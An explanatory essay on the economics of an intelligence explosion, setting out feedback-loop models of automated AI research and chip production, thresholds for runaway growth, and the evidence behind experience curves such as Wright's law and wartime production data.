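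Yudkowsky drew on an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s economists believed that a government could accept more inflation in exchange for lower unemployment, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past. When the US Federal Reserve tried it, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to model the causes behind a trend to predict what happens when a policy changes them. Yudkowsky considered replacing human researchers with AI to be such a change. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubted that anyone would still expect it to take 18 months to develop the next generation of chips.

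Lucas's point justifies distrust of simple extrapolation, but it gives no estimate of how much faster progress would be. Yudkowsky offered only a qualitative forecast of much faster growth. The outside view also doesn't always imply gradual change. Hanson listed past transitions from the first animal brains through humans and farming to industry, each with much faster growth than before. Extrapolating from these, he suggested that the economy might one day take only a week to a month to double, after a transition lasting a few years at most.

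### Three loops with different delays

The thought experiment assumes that every loop closes at once. AI companies are more likely to close them one at a time, and some loops are much slower than others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, distinguishes three loops.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods used to build better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, they take over research and design work at chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC and equipment makers such as ASML. In the chip production loop, robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories, and AI systems trained on the resulting chips design better robots.

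| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print enough new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% |

Forethought bases its odds, which it describes as very rough, on past returns to research and simple reasoning about robots. It assumes full automation and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation. Combining software with chip technology raises the estimated chance of acceleration to about 75 percent, and adding chip production raises it to about 90 percent, but the loops that look most likely to accelerate are also the slowest.

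Delays would limit acceleration even if research itself became almost instantaneous. Adding a fixed three months to each step of Yudkowsky's series gives intervals of 21, 12, 7.5 and 5.25 months, which approach three months instead of zero. Computing speed would still grow very fast, but it would not become infinite by a fixed date. To keep accelerating, researchers would have to shorten the delay or achieve more than one doubling per round. Forethought expects some of both. Developers can modify a finished model much faster than they can train a new one, and advanced AI might find quicker ways to build factories.

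Forethought expects companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research relies more on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robots. A software loop could therefore run for some time with a nearly fixed stock of chips, but it would be closed only if those chips were enough for its experiments. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves roughly a thousandfold and then slows down, and faster growth returns only after automation reaches the chip industry.

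### One-time gains or steeper curves

Experience curves apply most directly to the physical part of this story. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), also from Forethought, considers robots that build more robots. If the technology stays the same and materials remain available, the number of robots grows at a constant rate. Halving the cost of making a robot doubles that rate. So how quickly growth accelerates depends on how many times output must double before cost halves.

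They had no trustworthy data for robots, so they borrowed figures from other industries. Overall, they guess between one and five doublings, equivalent to learning rates of 50 percent to about 13 percent. Some of the underlying figures, including the one for Moore's law, measure total research spending instead of units produced, so the range mixes research curves with production curves.

A commenter on the post objected that all of these figures came from human engineers. The commenter expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience, so its costs would halve after fewer doublings. One of the post's authors instead suggested that if a superintelligence learns ten times as much from each robot, building 10 billion robots would teach it as much as 100 billion would teach people. Costs would drop once, when the superintelligence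 takes over, and then fall at the same learning rate as before.

The predictions of the two views diverge slowly. The table uses the earlier example of a product whose first unit costs $100. For the steeper curve, the learning rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, an increase chosen for illustration.

| Doublings of total output | Human engineers | Ten times as much learned per unit | Learning rate of 30 percent |
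|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $32.77 | $15.61 | $16.81 |
| 10 | $10.74 | $5.12 | $2.82 |
| 20 | $1.15 | $0.55 | $0.08 |

Learning ten times as much per unit cuts the cost by about 52 percent at every level of output. The steeper curve cuts it by a similar amount after five doublings of output and by far more after twenty.

The author objected that a permanently steeper curve implies an ever-growing advantage. A superintelligence might begin by learning ten times as much per unit as people do, but farther along the curve the ratio would have to exceed a thousand, and he saw no reason for it to grow. The commenter answered that the ratio grows whenever one side stops learning. Ten-year-olds running a robot factory might never make a working robot, however many they tried to build. Modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt because they understand the physics, while an ancient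 culture might have needed a thousand failures.

The author accepted much of this. He agreed that experience curves probably flatten near the limits of a technology until research opens a new approach, and that people might reach a final plateau that a superintelligence could pass. He also granted that a superintelligence might find better methods of learning, as people did with the scientific method, and gain an advantage of 10,000 to 1. If such gains arrived gradually, they would look much like a steeper curve.

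The remaining dispute was over why progress takes more and more experience. The author thought the usual explanation was that a more complex technology takes exponentially more work to improve, whoever does the work. But if people become less productive as a technology grows more complex, a smarter engineer might be slowed less and stay on a steeper curve. The commenter proposed comparing car companies, expecting their learning rates to differ. The author also expected differences, but thought they would disappear over a long enough run of production. Even a lasting difference would be weak evidence about superintelligence, because car companies all employ human engineers of broadly similar ability.

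## How strong a feedback loop must be to run away

Economists who expect gradual change and theorists who expect a takeoff both accept that technologies can help improve themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which takes a takeoff seriously, notes that better computer chips already power better tools for designing chips. Whether growth runs away therefore depends on how strong the feedback loop is, not just on whether one exists, and simple algebra gives the threshold.

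### Machines that build machines

The simplest case is an imaginary type of machine that can build copies of itself. The machines supply everything needed to build more of them, including energy, materials and labor. They never wear out, so the number in use, K, equals the total ever built. Their owners always assign the same share of them to building more.

If a machine always took the same effort to build, twice as many machines would build twice as many new ones each year, and the stock would grow at a constant rate. Wright's law adds a second effect. Once K machines exist, the next one costs only K^(−b) times as much as the first, so the same effort produces K^b times as many. Together the two effects give

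dK/dt = a × K × K^b = a × K^(1 + b)

where dK/dt is the number of new machines per year and a is a constant. Dividing by K gives the growth rate, a × K^b, which rises with K whenever b is above zero.

With a learning rate of 20 percent, each doubling of the stock cuts the cost of a machine by a fifth, so the next doubling takes 0.8 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, all of them together take

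1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years

The stock is about a thousand times its original size after 4.5 years and a million times after 4.9 years. The total time for all the doublings is the first doubling time divided by the learning rate. If the first doubling takes one year, the total is 20 years at a 5 percent learning rate and 2.5 years at 40 percent. In a closed loop, any positive learning rate therefore produces runaway growth, though a lower rate delays it.

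Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast such a loop might grow without any learning. He used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumed that robots had replaced all human labor. With the fastest possible expansion, physical output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he included construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling took 20 months. Growth was exponential but did not run away, because Binder held technology fixed. Adding a 20 percent learning rate to a yearly doubling would produce the five-year series above. The estimate is rough because the tables describe factories designed around human workers.

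No real stock of machines could follow the series to its end. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests fruit flies as a guide to how fast complex things could copy themselves, since their populations can double in days. In the example, the doubling time falls to about four days after 20 doublings, so a limit of that kind would still let the stock grow about a million-fold.

### When machines still need workers

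Now suppose that machines supply only a share f of the inputs, measured by cost, and a fixed number of people supply the rest. In the simplest version, 1 percent more machines then raises production by f percent, before any learning, and the equation becomes

dK/dt = a × K^(f + b)

The growth rate is now a × K^(f + b − 1), which rises only if f + b is greater than 1. With a 20 percent learning rate, b is about 0.32, so machines must supply more than about 68 percent of the inputs for the growth rate to rise. The table shows what happens above and below that share if the first doubling takes a year.

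| Share of inputs from machines (f) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.26 times | unlimited |
| 50% | 1.13 times | unlimited |
| 70% | 0.98 times | 66 years |
| 80% | 0.92 times | 12 years |
| 90% | 0.86 times | 7 years |
| 100% | 0.80 times | 5 years |

In Jones and Tonetti's data, machines accounted for about 35 percent of income in American private business. At that share, growth slows even though machines help to build machines and become cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production. The real economy kept growing steadily partly because the number of workers and researchers grew too. The threshold share for runaway growth depends heavily on the learning rate, falling from about 93 percent for an industry with a 5 percent learning rate to about 26 percent for one with a 40 percent rate.

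A loop that barely crosses the threshold accelerates very slowly, as the 66 years at 70 percent show. It may also fall back below the threshold. The equation assumes that f stays the same however plentiful machines become, but in the weak-link model f shrinks as they become more plentiful. Machines would have to keep taking over new tasks for the loop to stay above the threshold.

### Research loops

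Forecasts about automated AI research need a similar equation for a research curve. Most economists start from one that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The parameter β represents diminishing returns.

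When the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β). As the technology advances, growth slows if β is positive and stays constant if β is zero. If β is negative, each discovery makes the next one so much easier that growth accelerates. Estimates for industries from farming to semiconductors put β above zero, so growth slows over time with a fixed team.

Automation changes the result because the technology now supplies the researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the usual way to model this. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. With a fixed stock of chips, the equation becomes

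dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

where k is another constant. Growth now accelerates if β is less than λ, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if β is greater. Automation doesn't make ideas any easier to find, but it lets the loop tolerate diminishing returns up to λ.

If λ is 1, each doubling of the technology takes 2^β times as much work as the last. The returns to research, r, are then 1/β, and the threshold is r = 1.

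| β | Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last, fixed human team | Each doubling compared with the last, AI does all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | same time | half as long |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times as long | 0.7 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | twice as long | same time |
| 2 | 0.5 | four times as long | twice as long |

Yudkowsky's uploads correspond to the top row, and Kurzweil's suggestion that difficulty might keep pace with the machines corresponds to β = 1.

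*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains the threshold with a system in which 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output. The system reinvests a tenth of its output, or 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. Once the inputs reach 400, growing by 1 percent takes 4 units. If output has also doubled, to 40, reinvesting a tenth is just enough to keep growth at 1 percent. If output has tripled to 60, reinvesting a tenth adds 6 units, and growth rises to 1.5 percent.

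Their historical example is the human population. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, and the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm, so the food supply more than doubled each time the population doubled. Ord cites research by Kremer, who found that the population's growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size. This may be the best historical case of a loop above the threshold, because people, unlike machine tools or chips, supplied both the labor and the ideas.

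### Several loops at once

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine research loops in different fields with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Their column about this work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the threshold at automating only 13 percent of tasks, provided that AI takes over the same share in every sector.

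A simplified calculation shows how the number can be so low. The supply of AI labor depends on software efficiency, chip performance per dollar, and spending on chips. Suppose this supply rises by 1 percent and AI does a share f of the tasks everywhere. Research input in each field then rises by f percent, and dividing this increase by the field's β gives the extra progress.

For chips, β is about 0.2, based on the history of Moore's law, so the gain is 5f percent. For software, β is probably near 1, so the gain is f percent. For technology in the rest of the economy, β is about 3, so the gain is f/3 percent. But higher output also pays for more machinery, which raises output again and brings the total to about 0.56f percent if labor's share of income is 60 percent. AI workers also raise output directly, by f percent once the extra machinery is included, and spending on chips rises with output.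 The loop runs away if these gains add up to more than the original 1 percent.

| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Combined gain | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research only | 5f | 20% |
| Chip and software research | 6f | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.56f | 13% |

This arithmetic leaves out parts of the paper's model. It makes automating a task in chip research five times as powerful as automating one in production, whereas the paper reports a ratio of about ten. In both the arithmetic and the model, the threshold is low largely because chips have improved so fast. If β for chips were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for the whole economy would rise from 13 to 28 percent.

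In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. By the arithmetic above, software contributes 1 and the other sectors about 0.33, for a total of 1.33. If β for software were 1.5, the total would be almost exactly 1, and the explosion would come very late or never. Davidson and colleagues warn that an explosive economy that starts near the threshold may still take many decades to diverge.

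The history of automation is another reason for caution. By Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate, machines took over far more than 13 percent of tasks in American private business after 1950 without causing explosive growth, though many of those machines had little to do with computing. The threshold also assumes that there are no bottlenecks, so that abundant AI labor can always make up for scarce human labor. The paper that proposes the threshold acknowledges that this is unrealistic, but finds that explosive growth is still possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

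*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out how fast that would have to be in AI research. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI already handles, from capability, the share of tasks AI can handle.

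Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold up the research. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. For example, suppose β and λ both equal 1 and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Each doubling of the technology must then more than double the work a chip can do and cut the share of tasks left to people by more than 24 percent. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the required cut is 38 percent. People always keep some tasks in this model, so runaway growth doesn't require complete automation. Tadepalli's simulations produced runaway growth in 49 percent of cases, although he left out possible shortages of computing power for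 training and experiments.

### Multiplying along the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for loops with any number of steps. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps. When algorithmic efficiency is the only thing that accumulates, its growth accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

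Cunningham and colleagues' basic model of AI research has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect how hard it is to find better ones, which contributes 1 − β to the total strength. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up research. Suppose β is 0.8, so the first loop contributes 0.2. If 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and each percent of capability speeds up research by 0.3 percent, the second loop contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The total is 0.8, which is below 1, so growth slows. If each percent of capability sped up research by 0.5 percent instead, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude from current data that the real total is still below 1 but rising.

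Because the elasticities multiply, one weak step weakens the whole loop. Better chips may greatly improve design software, but if that software does little to speed up the next generation of chips, the loop is weak. This was roughly Yudkowsky's guess about Intel. A loop can also be strong in one area and have little effect elsewhere. AI that gets very good at optimizing algorithms may speed up its own improvement without becoming much more useful to the rest of the economy.

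The steps can be spread across several companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number as the ratio of the gain from each improvement to the growing difficulty of the next. If the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from round to round, as with the neutrons in Fermi's reactor. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they reach 1.1. The leaks that Hanson expected to keep any one group from pulling far ahead could therefore push a whole industry above 1.

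### How fast a strong loop can go

Continuous equations like the ones above can reach infinity by a fixed date because they allow infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time. A minimum time per round, such as the three-month delay added to Yudkowsky's series, rules this out, and Ord shows that even enormous gains per round cannot make up for it. Suppose a system starts at a level of 1 and each year adds the square of its current level. Its level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The growth rate rises every year, so this is runaway growth, but the level is finite on every date. It could reach infinity only if the rounds shortened quickly enough for infinitely many to fit in a finite time, as the machine doublings did. Ord considers that highly unlikely in practice.

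Delays also limit what extra researchers can achieve. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 1.5, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most half in each development cycle, however much research the laboratory does.

Trammell (2026) adds in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some research steps have to happen in order. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The usual equation has no ceiling on the speed of progress, since doubling the number of researchers always multiplies that speed by the same factor. Better tools can raise the ceiling, for example a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once. If the ceiling rises at least as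 fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual threshold holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and below a certain rate automation speeds up growth without causing an explosion. Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable, but notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast this ceiling rises.

### Why a spurt can fade

The elasticities in a loop can change as the technology improves, so a loop can start above the threshold and later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and think spurts are likely in AI because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others.

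Suppose that training a model requires two steps, each of which takes 50 hours of computing. AI repeatedly halves the time for one step but can't improve the other. The total falls from 100 hours to 75 and then 62.5, but it never drops below 50. The improving step's share of the total falls from a half to a third and then a fifth, so each further gain in that step matters less. If the loop through this step had a strength of 1.2 at the start, it would fall to 0.8 after a single halving. The spurt ends unless AI speeds up the other step too.

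Some methods also have little room to improve. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already reach 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes a lot of resources.

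Even without a separate bottleneck, a whole field can become harder to improve as it nears its limits. In Burtsev's example, difficulty is twice its initial level when a technology is halfway to its limit and five times that level at 80 percent. If the gain from each improvement stays constant, a reproduction number that starts at 2.5 falls to 1.25 at the halfway point, 1 at 60 percent and 0.5 at 80 percent. A new approach could raise the limit and start another spurt.

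Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's model, hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, and a loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may look like ordinary growth for some time. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need to know how much each generation of a technology helped to produce the next, and how much more work the next generation required.

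## What experience curves measure, and how automation changes them

The machine-building loop described above accelerates because each new machine makes the next one cheaper. That step relies on Wright's law, but an experience curve only shows that cost was lower when people had made more units. If cost would have fallen just as fast without the extra units, b in the equation is really zero, and even a closed loop only grows at a constant rate. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends on how much of the learning rate comes from output itself, which is hard to establish.

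### Two trends that look like one

Suppose that a product's total output grows by 30 percent a year. Its cost falls by 10 percent a year for unrelated reasons, such as discoveries in another industry. Treat both as continuous rates, so that the logarithm of output rises by 0.30 a year and the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10. A plot of cost against output on logarithmic scales is then a straight line, with the exponent

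b = 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33

The apparent learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.33), or about 21 percent (24 percent if both rates compound once a year instead). The first figure is close to the classic one for airplanes, although nobody in the example has learned anything from production. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that two exponential trends always combine this way.

The table gives three explanations that fit the example equally well. Their predictions differ only if output starts to grow twice as fast.

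| Cause of the falling cost | True learning rate | Yearly fall in cost, output growing 30% | Yearly fall in cost, output growing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Half time, half output | 11% | 10% | 15% |
| Output alone | 21% | 10% | 20% |

Real data contain similar puzzles. In the 51-product collection that Lafond and colleagues used for their forecasts, isopropyl alcohol and wind turbines both became a little under 4 percent cheaper each year. But total output grew by about 2 percent a year for alcohol and about 36 percent for turbines, so their apparent learning rates are 69 percent and 5 percent. Something other than output probably lowered the price of alcohol, although its producers may have learned vastly more from each doubling than turbine makers did. The evidence is limited because the alcohol series covers only nine years.

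### What forecasting tests can settle

One way to compare explanations is by how well they predict. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the costs that followed. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a steady time trend.

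A third formula used yearly output instead of total output, on the theory that large factories produce each unit more cheaply. It did worse over short periods, which suggests that total output contains information that yearly output lacks. But the difference was small, so economies of scale may explain much of what looks like learning. Nagy and colleagues dropped a formula that combined total output with time because it fitted the past well but its forecasts had large, erratic errors. Total output and time tend to rise together, so small accidents in the data determine how much of the decline in cost is attributed to each.

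In the later test by Lafond and colleagues, the errors in forecasts based on Wright's law were about as large as expected if the law were true. But forecasts based on the time trend were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Even large swings in production give researchers limited help in separating the effect of output from the effect of time, because a running total smooths them out. If a factory that has made 1,000 units makes 100 more in one year and 200 in the next, its yearly output doubles, but the growth rate of its total rises only from 10 to 18 percent. Researchers need cases where production changes so abruptly that even the total departs from its trend, and Nagy and colleagues had too few of them.

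### Nordhaus's critique

In work published in 2009 and 2014, the economist William Nordhaus added that lower costs also increase output. If a product becomes cheaper for any reason, people buy more of it, and its total output grows faster. A curve fitted to the data therefore treats the extra sales as a cause of the lower cost, even though they were partly an effect of it.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model. Time lowers cost at a rate a, and output lowers it with a true exponent b. Demand would grow at a rate d if the price stayed the same, and it rises by ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price. If output grows exponentially, the curve has the exponent

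apparent b = (a + b × d) / (d + a × ε)

Suppose the true learning rate is 10 percent, so b is about 0.15, and time lowers cost by 5 percent a year. If d is 20 percent and ε is 1, the apparent exponent is 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32, which corresponds to a learning rate of 20 percent, twice the true rate. Output grows by 29 percent a year and cost falls by 9 percent, so the data look almost the same as in the first example. The formula returns the true exponent only when a is zero.

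When Nordhaus added a time trend to real experience curves, some of the estimated exponents changed more than tenfold and many became implausible. Producers may still learn from production, but these results show that ordinary industrial data can't be used to measure how much.

### Wartime production as an experiment

The Second World War came closer to a controlled test. Governments ordered weapons because their armies needed them, so falling costs were not the main reason for rising output. The US War Department's procurement board wrote in 1943 that the criterion was "not low costs but victory". Orders also changed abruptly. Ford began making one model of armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring, but labor hours per car kept falling throughout.

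Data from one such car can't settle the question, since a time trend would also explain hours that fall while production drops. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore assembled three large datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labor hours, mostly for aircraft, including 23 from Ford's archives. The second pairs an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third consists of price indices for branches of the War Department. The table shows their exponents as learning rates.

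| Data | Learning rate if only output matters | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of the decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that output and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. This is the best broad evidence that making more of a product lowers its cost. The B-17 plant that Mishina studied stopped improving when production slowed, and he took this as evidence that total output was not a cause. The wider wartime data do not follow that pattern.

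The even split is only approximate. If each branch has its own time trend, the effect of output on contract prices disappears, although the estimates become too uncertain to rule out the original result. The results also depend on assumptions about how many units were made before the war. For the Black Widow fighter, for example, Lafond and colleagues added 136 hypothetical earlier airplanes to the 680 built during the war. They found that no plausible assumption of this kind raised the share due to time above about 70 percent.

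Even a rough correction changes how much automation runaway growth requires. If output causes only half the decline behind a 20 percent learning rate, b falls from 0.32 to 0.16. In the machine-building equation, machines would then have to supply 84 percent of the inputs, instead of 68 percent, before growth accelerated. The part of the decline due to time would still make machines cheaper, but building more machines would not speed up that part.

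### Equipment and research behind the curve

The wartime test separates the effect of output from the effect of time, but it doesn't show what happened inside the factories. Tools could have improved and research could have increased as output grew, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data for individual products.

American yards built large numbers of Liberty ships, which were standardized cargo vessels, and the labor hours needed for each ship fell steeply. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed this fall to the experience of workers and organizations. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used archival records of investment and quality and found that much of the apparent learning reflected additional equipment. Part of the gain had also come from lowering the ships' quality. Output per worker did rise, but repeated practice accounted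 for less of the increase than economists had believed.

Research can also make it look as though production experience lowered costs. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, fitted experience curves to 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company, then used its cost and research records and its staff's knowledge to explain why some costs had fallen faster than others. The link between cost and output was strongest for products on which the company had run specific projects, especially research into the production process. Production experience had mostly neither prompted nor informed that research.

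Past output mattered because it was related to how much the company expected to sell. A research project that costs $1 million and saves $1 per kilogram is worth funding only if the company expects to sell more than a million kilograms, so managers choose projects for products with large markets. Those products then become cheaper, and their costs follow an experience curve. The evidence comes from a single firm, but few other studies have had such detailed records of why costs fell.

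Outside events can also raise costs by more than learning lowers them. McNerney and colleagues found that the cost of building American coal plants fell until 1970 and then rose until 1990, partly because new plants needed pollution controls. Wright's law doesn't allow for such a rise, because it predicts that cost falls as total output to date grows, and that total never shrinks.

### Why linked parts slow improvement

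If research drives much of the decline, an experience curve needs an explanation that doesn't depend on workers practicing the same task. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives one from trial and error.

In a simple model, engineers repeatedly try a random new version of a component, whose cost can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and keep it only if it is cheaper. When the cost is 0.5, half of their attempts succeed, but at 0.1 only one in ten does. Each success cuts the cost in half on average, so every halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. Cost is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the number of attempts, which is a learning rate of 50 percent.

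Engineers can't change most components without changing others. A heavier engine may need stronger mountings and a different cooling system. In the model, each change affects d components, including the one the engineers chose to change. All d receive random new costs, and the engineers keep the change only if the combined cost is lower. If two linked parts each cost 0.1, a random change lowers their combined cost 2 percent of the time. With three such parts, the chance is less than half a percent.

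The exponent is then b = 1/(γ × d), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The table assumes γ = 1, which means all new costs are equally likely.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Chance of success when each part costs 0.1 | Learning rate per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 13% |

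Three linked parts are enough to flatten a very steep experience curve into the familiar one for airplanes. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run slope, so a machine with a thousand loosely connected parts could improve faster than one with ten parts that all depend on one another.

When some parts have more links than others, the hardest one to improve becomes a bottleneck. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven components, in which improving one component required changes to at least four, while improving the next hardest required changes to two. The first component gradually came to account for most of the cost. Total cost then stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply on the rare occasions when a change improved that component. A technology can thus seem to have stopped improving when further improvement is still possible but unlikely on any one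 attempt.

*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, an empirical study of technologies such as batteries and flywheels, supports the model's main prediction that links between parts slow progress. The model's exact exponents are harder to test because nobody can measure γ directly.

The model counts attempts, so it can describe research as well as production. If A is the reciprocal of cost, its central equation has the same form as Jones's research equation, with β equal to γ × d and λ equal to 1. An automated research loop would then run away only if γ × d were below 1. When γ is 1, γ × d is exactly 1 for an isolated component and well above 1 for three linked components, so neither would run away.

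This result applies to blind trial and error, and McNerney and colleagues note that an intelligent designer should do better. Engineers use theory to rule out most bad ideas before building anything. They can also redesign a product so that its parts depend less on one another, which would lower d and steepen the curve. An AI system that understood the design might gain a great deal from this kind of redesign, but one that only tried more designs would gain little from it.

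### Machine-paced work

There is some old evidence that automation flattens experience curves. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, compared types of aircraft production. Where assembly by hand made up three quarters of the direct labor and machine work the rest, the learning rate was commonly 20 percent. It fell to about 15 percent when the two were equal, and to about 10 percent when assembly was a quarter. He argued that people learn, so an operation with fewer people has less capacity for learning.

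The three figures fit a simple average in which assembly has a learning rate of 25 percent and machine work has one of 5 percent. If so, an experience curve should flatten even when nobody installs new machines. Suppose an airplane takes 75 hours of assembly and 25 hours of machine work. After ten doublings of output, the assembly takes about 4 hours and the machine work about 15. Because most of the remaining hours are machine work, the overall learning rate has dropped from 20 percent to about 9 percent.

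Automation would then affect the machine-building loop in two opposite ways, raising f, the share of inputs that machines supply, but lowering b. If Hirschmann's pattern held all the way to full automation, machines would have to supply about 89 percent of the inputs for growth to accelerate, up from 68 percent. A fully automated loop would still run away, but all its doublings together would take 20 years instead of five. These estimates stretch his figures, which describe the working hours of people who run machines and stop at three-quarters machine work.

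The evidence for the pattern is also thin. Hirschmann gave the aircraft figures as rules of thumb, so he looked for support in oil refining, where machines set the pace. At one cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels, the time needed to process 100,000 barrels fell by about 10 percent with each doubling of the total processed. A repetitive maintenance job that people did at a General Electric plant improved by 24 percent per doubling. Both results match his expectation, but each comes from a single case.

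Hirschmann's figure for building new cracking units is less convincing. Their cost fell by about 20 percent for each doubling of installed capacity, which he attributed to the large amount of assembly in construction. The estimate rests on two data points, from 1942 and 1955. The later design needed only a third as much steel for the same capacity, and Hirschmann judged that better designs had contributed far more than better ways of building. The steep curve is therefore weak evidence of how fast construction crews learned.

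Memory chips, which are made in highly automated factories, had an apparent learning rate of about 38 percent in Lafond and colleagues' data. This is strong evidence that automation doesn't always flatten the curve. Most likely, a machine running a fixed process improves slowly, while engineers who keep redesigning the product and the process can cut costs quickly in any industry.

### Machines that learn

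The machines of 1964 repeated whatever their operators had set them to do. A robot that adjusts its own movements after each attempt can learn, and its owner could copy what it learned to every other robot of the same type. Hirschmann expected slow learning because few people were present to learn, but that reason would no longer apply.

His cracking units suggest what might limit such a machine. Designers had built safety margins into the critical equipment, and operators gradually learned how much of those margins they could use. Units about a year and a half old ran at around 116 percent of their design capacity, and four-year-old units at around 125 percent. Further gains took more and more money and ingenuity, because the operators had to replace whichever piece of equipment was limiting the rest. Learning software might find the safe limits in weeks, but gains would then stop until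 someone replaced the limiting equipment, such as an undersized pump. On a fixed design, faster learning would mostly produce the same savings sooner.

Software also keeps what it has learned, but this may be a smaller advantage than it seems. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) found that the shipyards lost much less of their experience than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none. A larger advantage could come when production switches to a new model. According to Hirschmann, when an aircraft plant made such a switch, labor hours rose back to about where they had started for the previous model. Robots that could apply old skills to a new design would avoid much of that increase.

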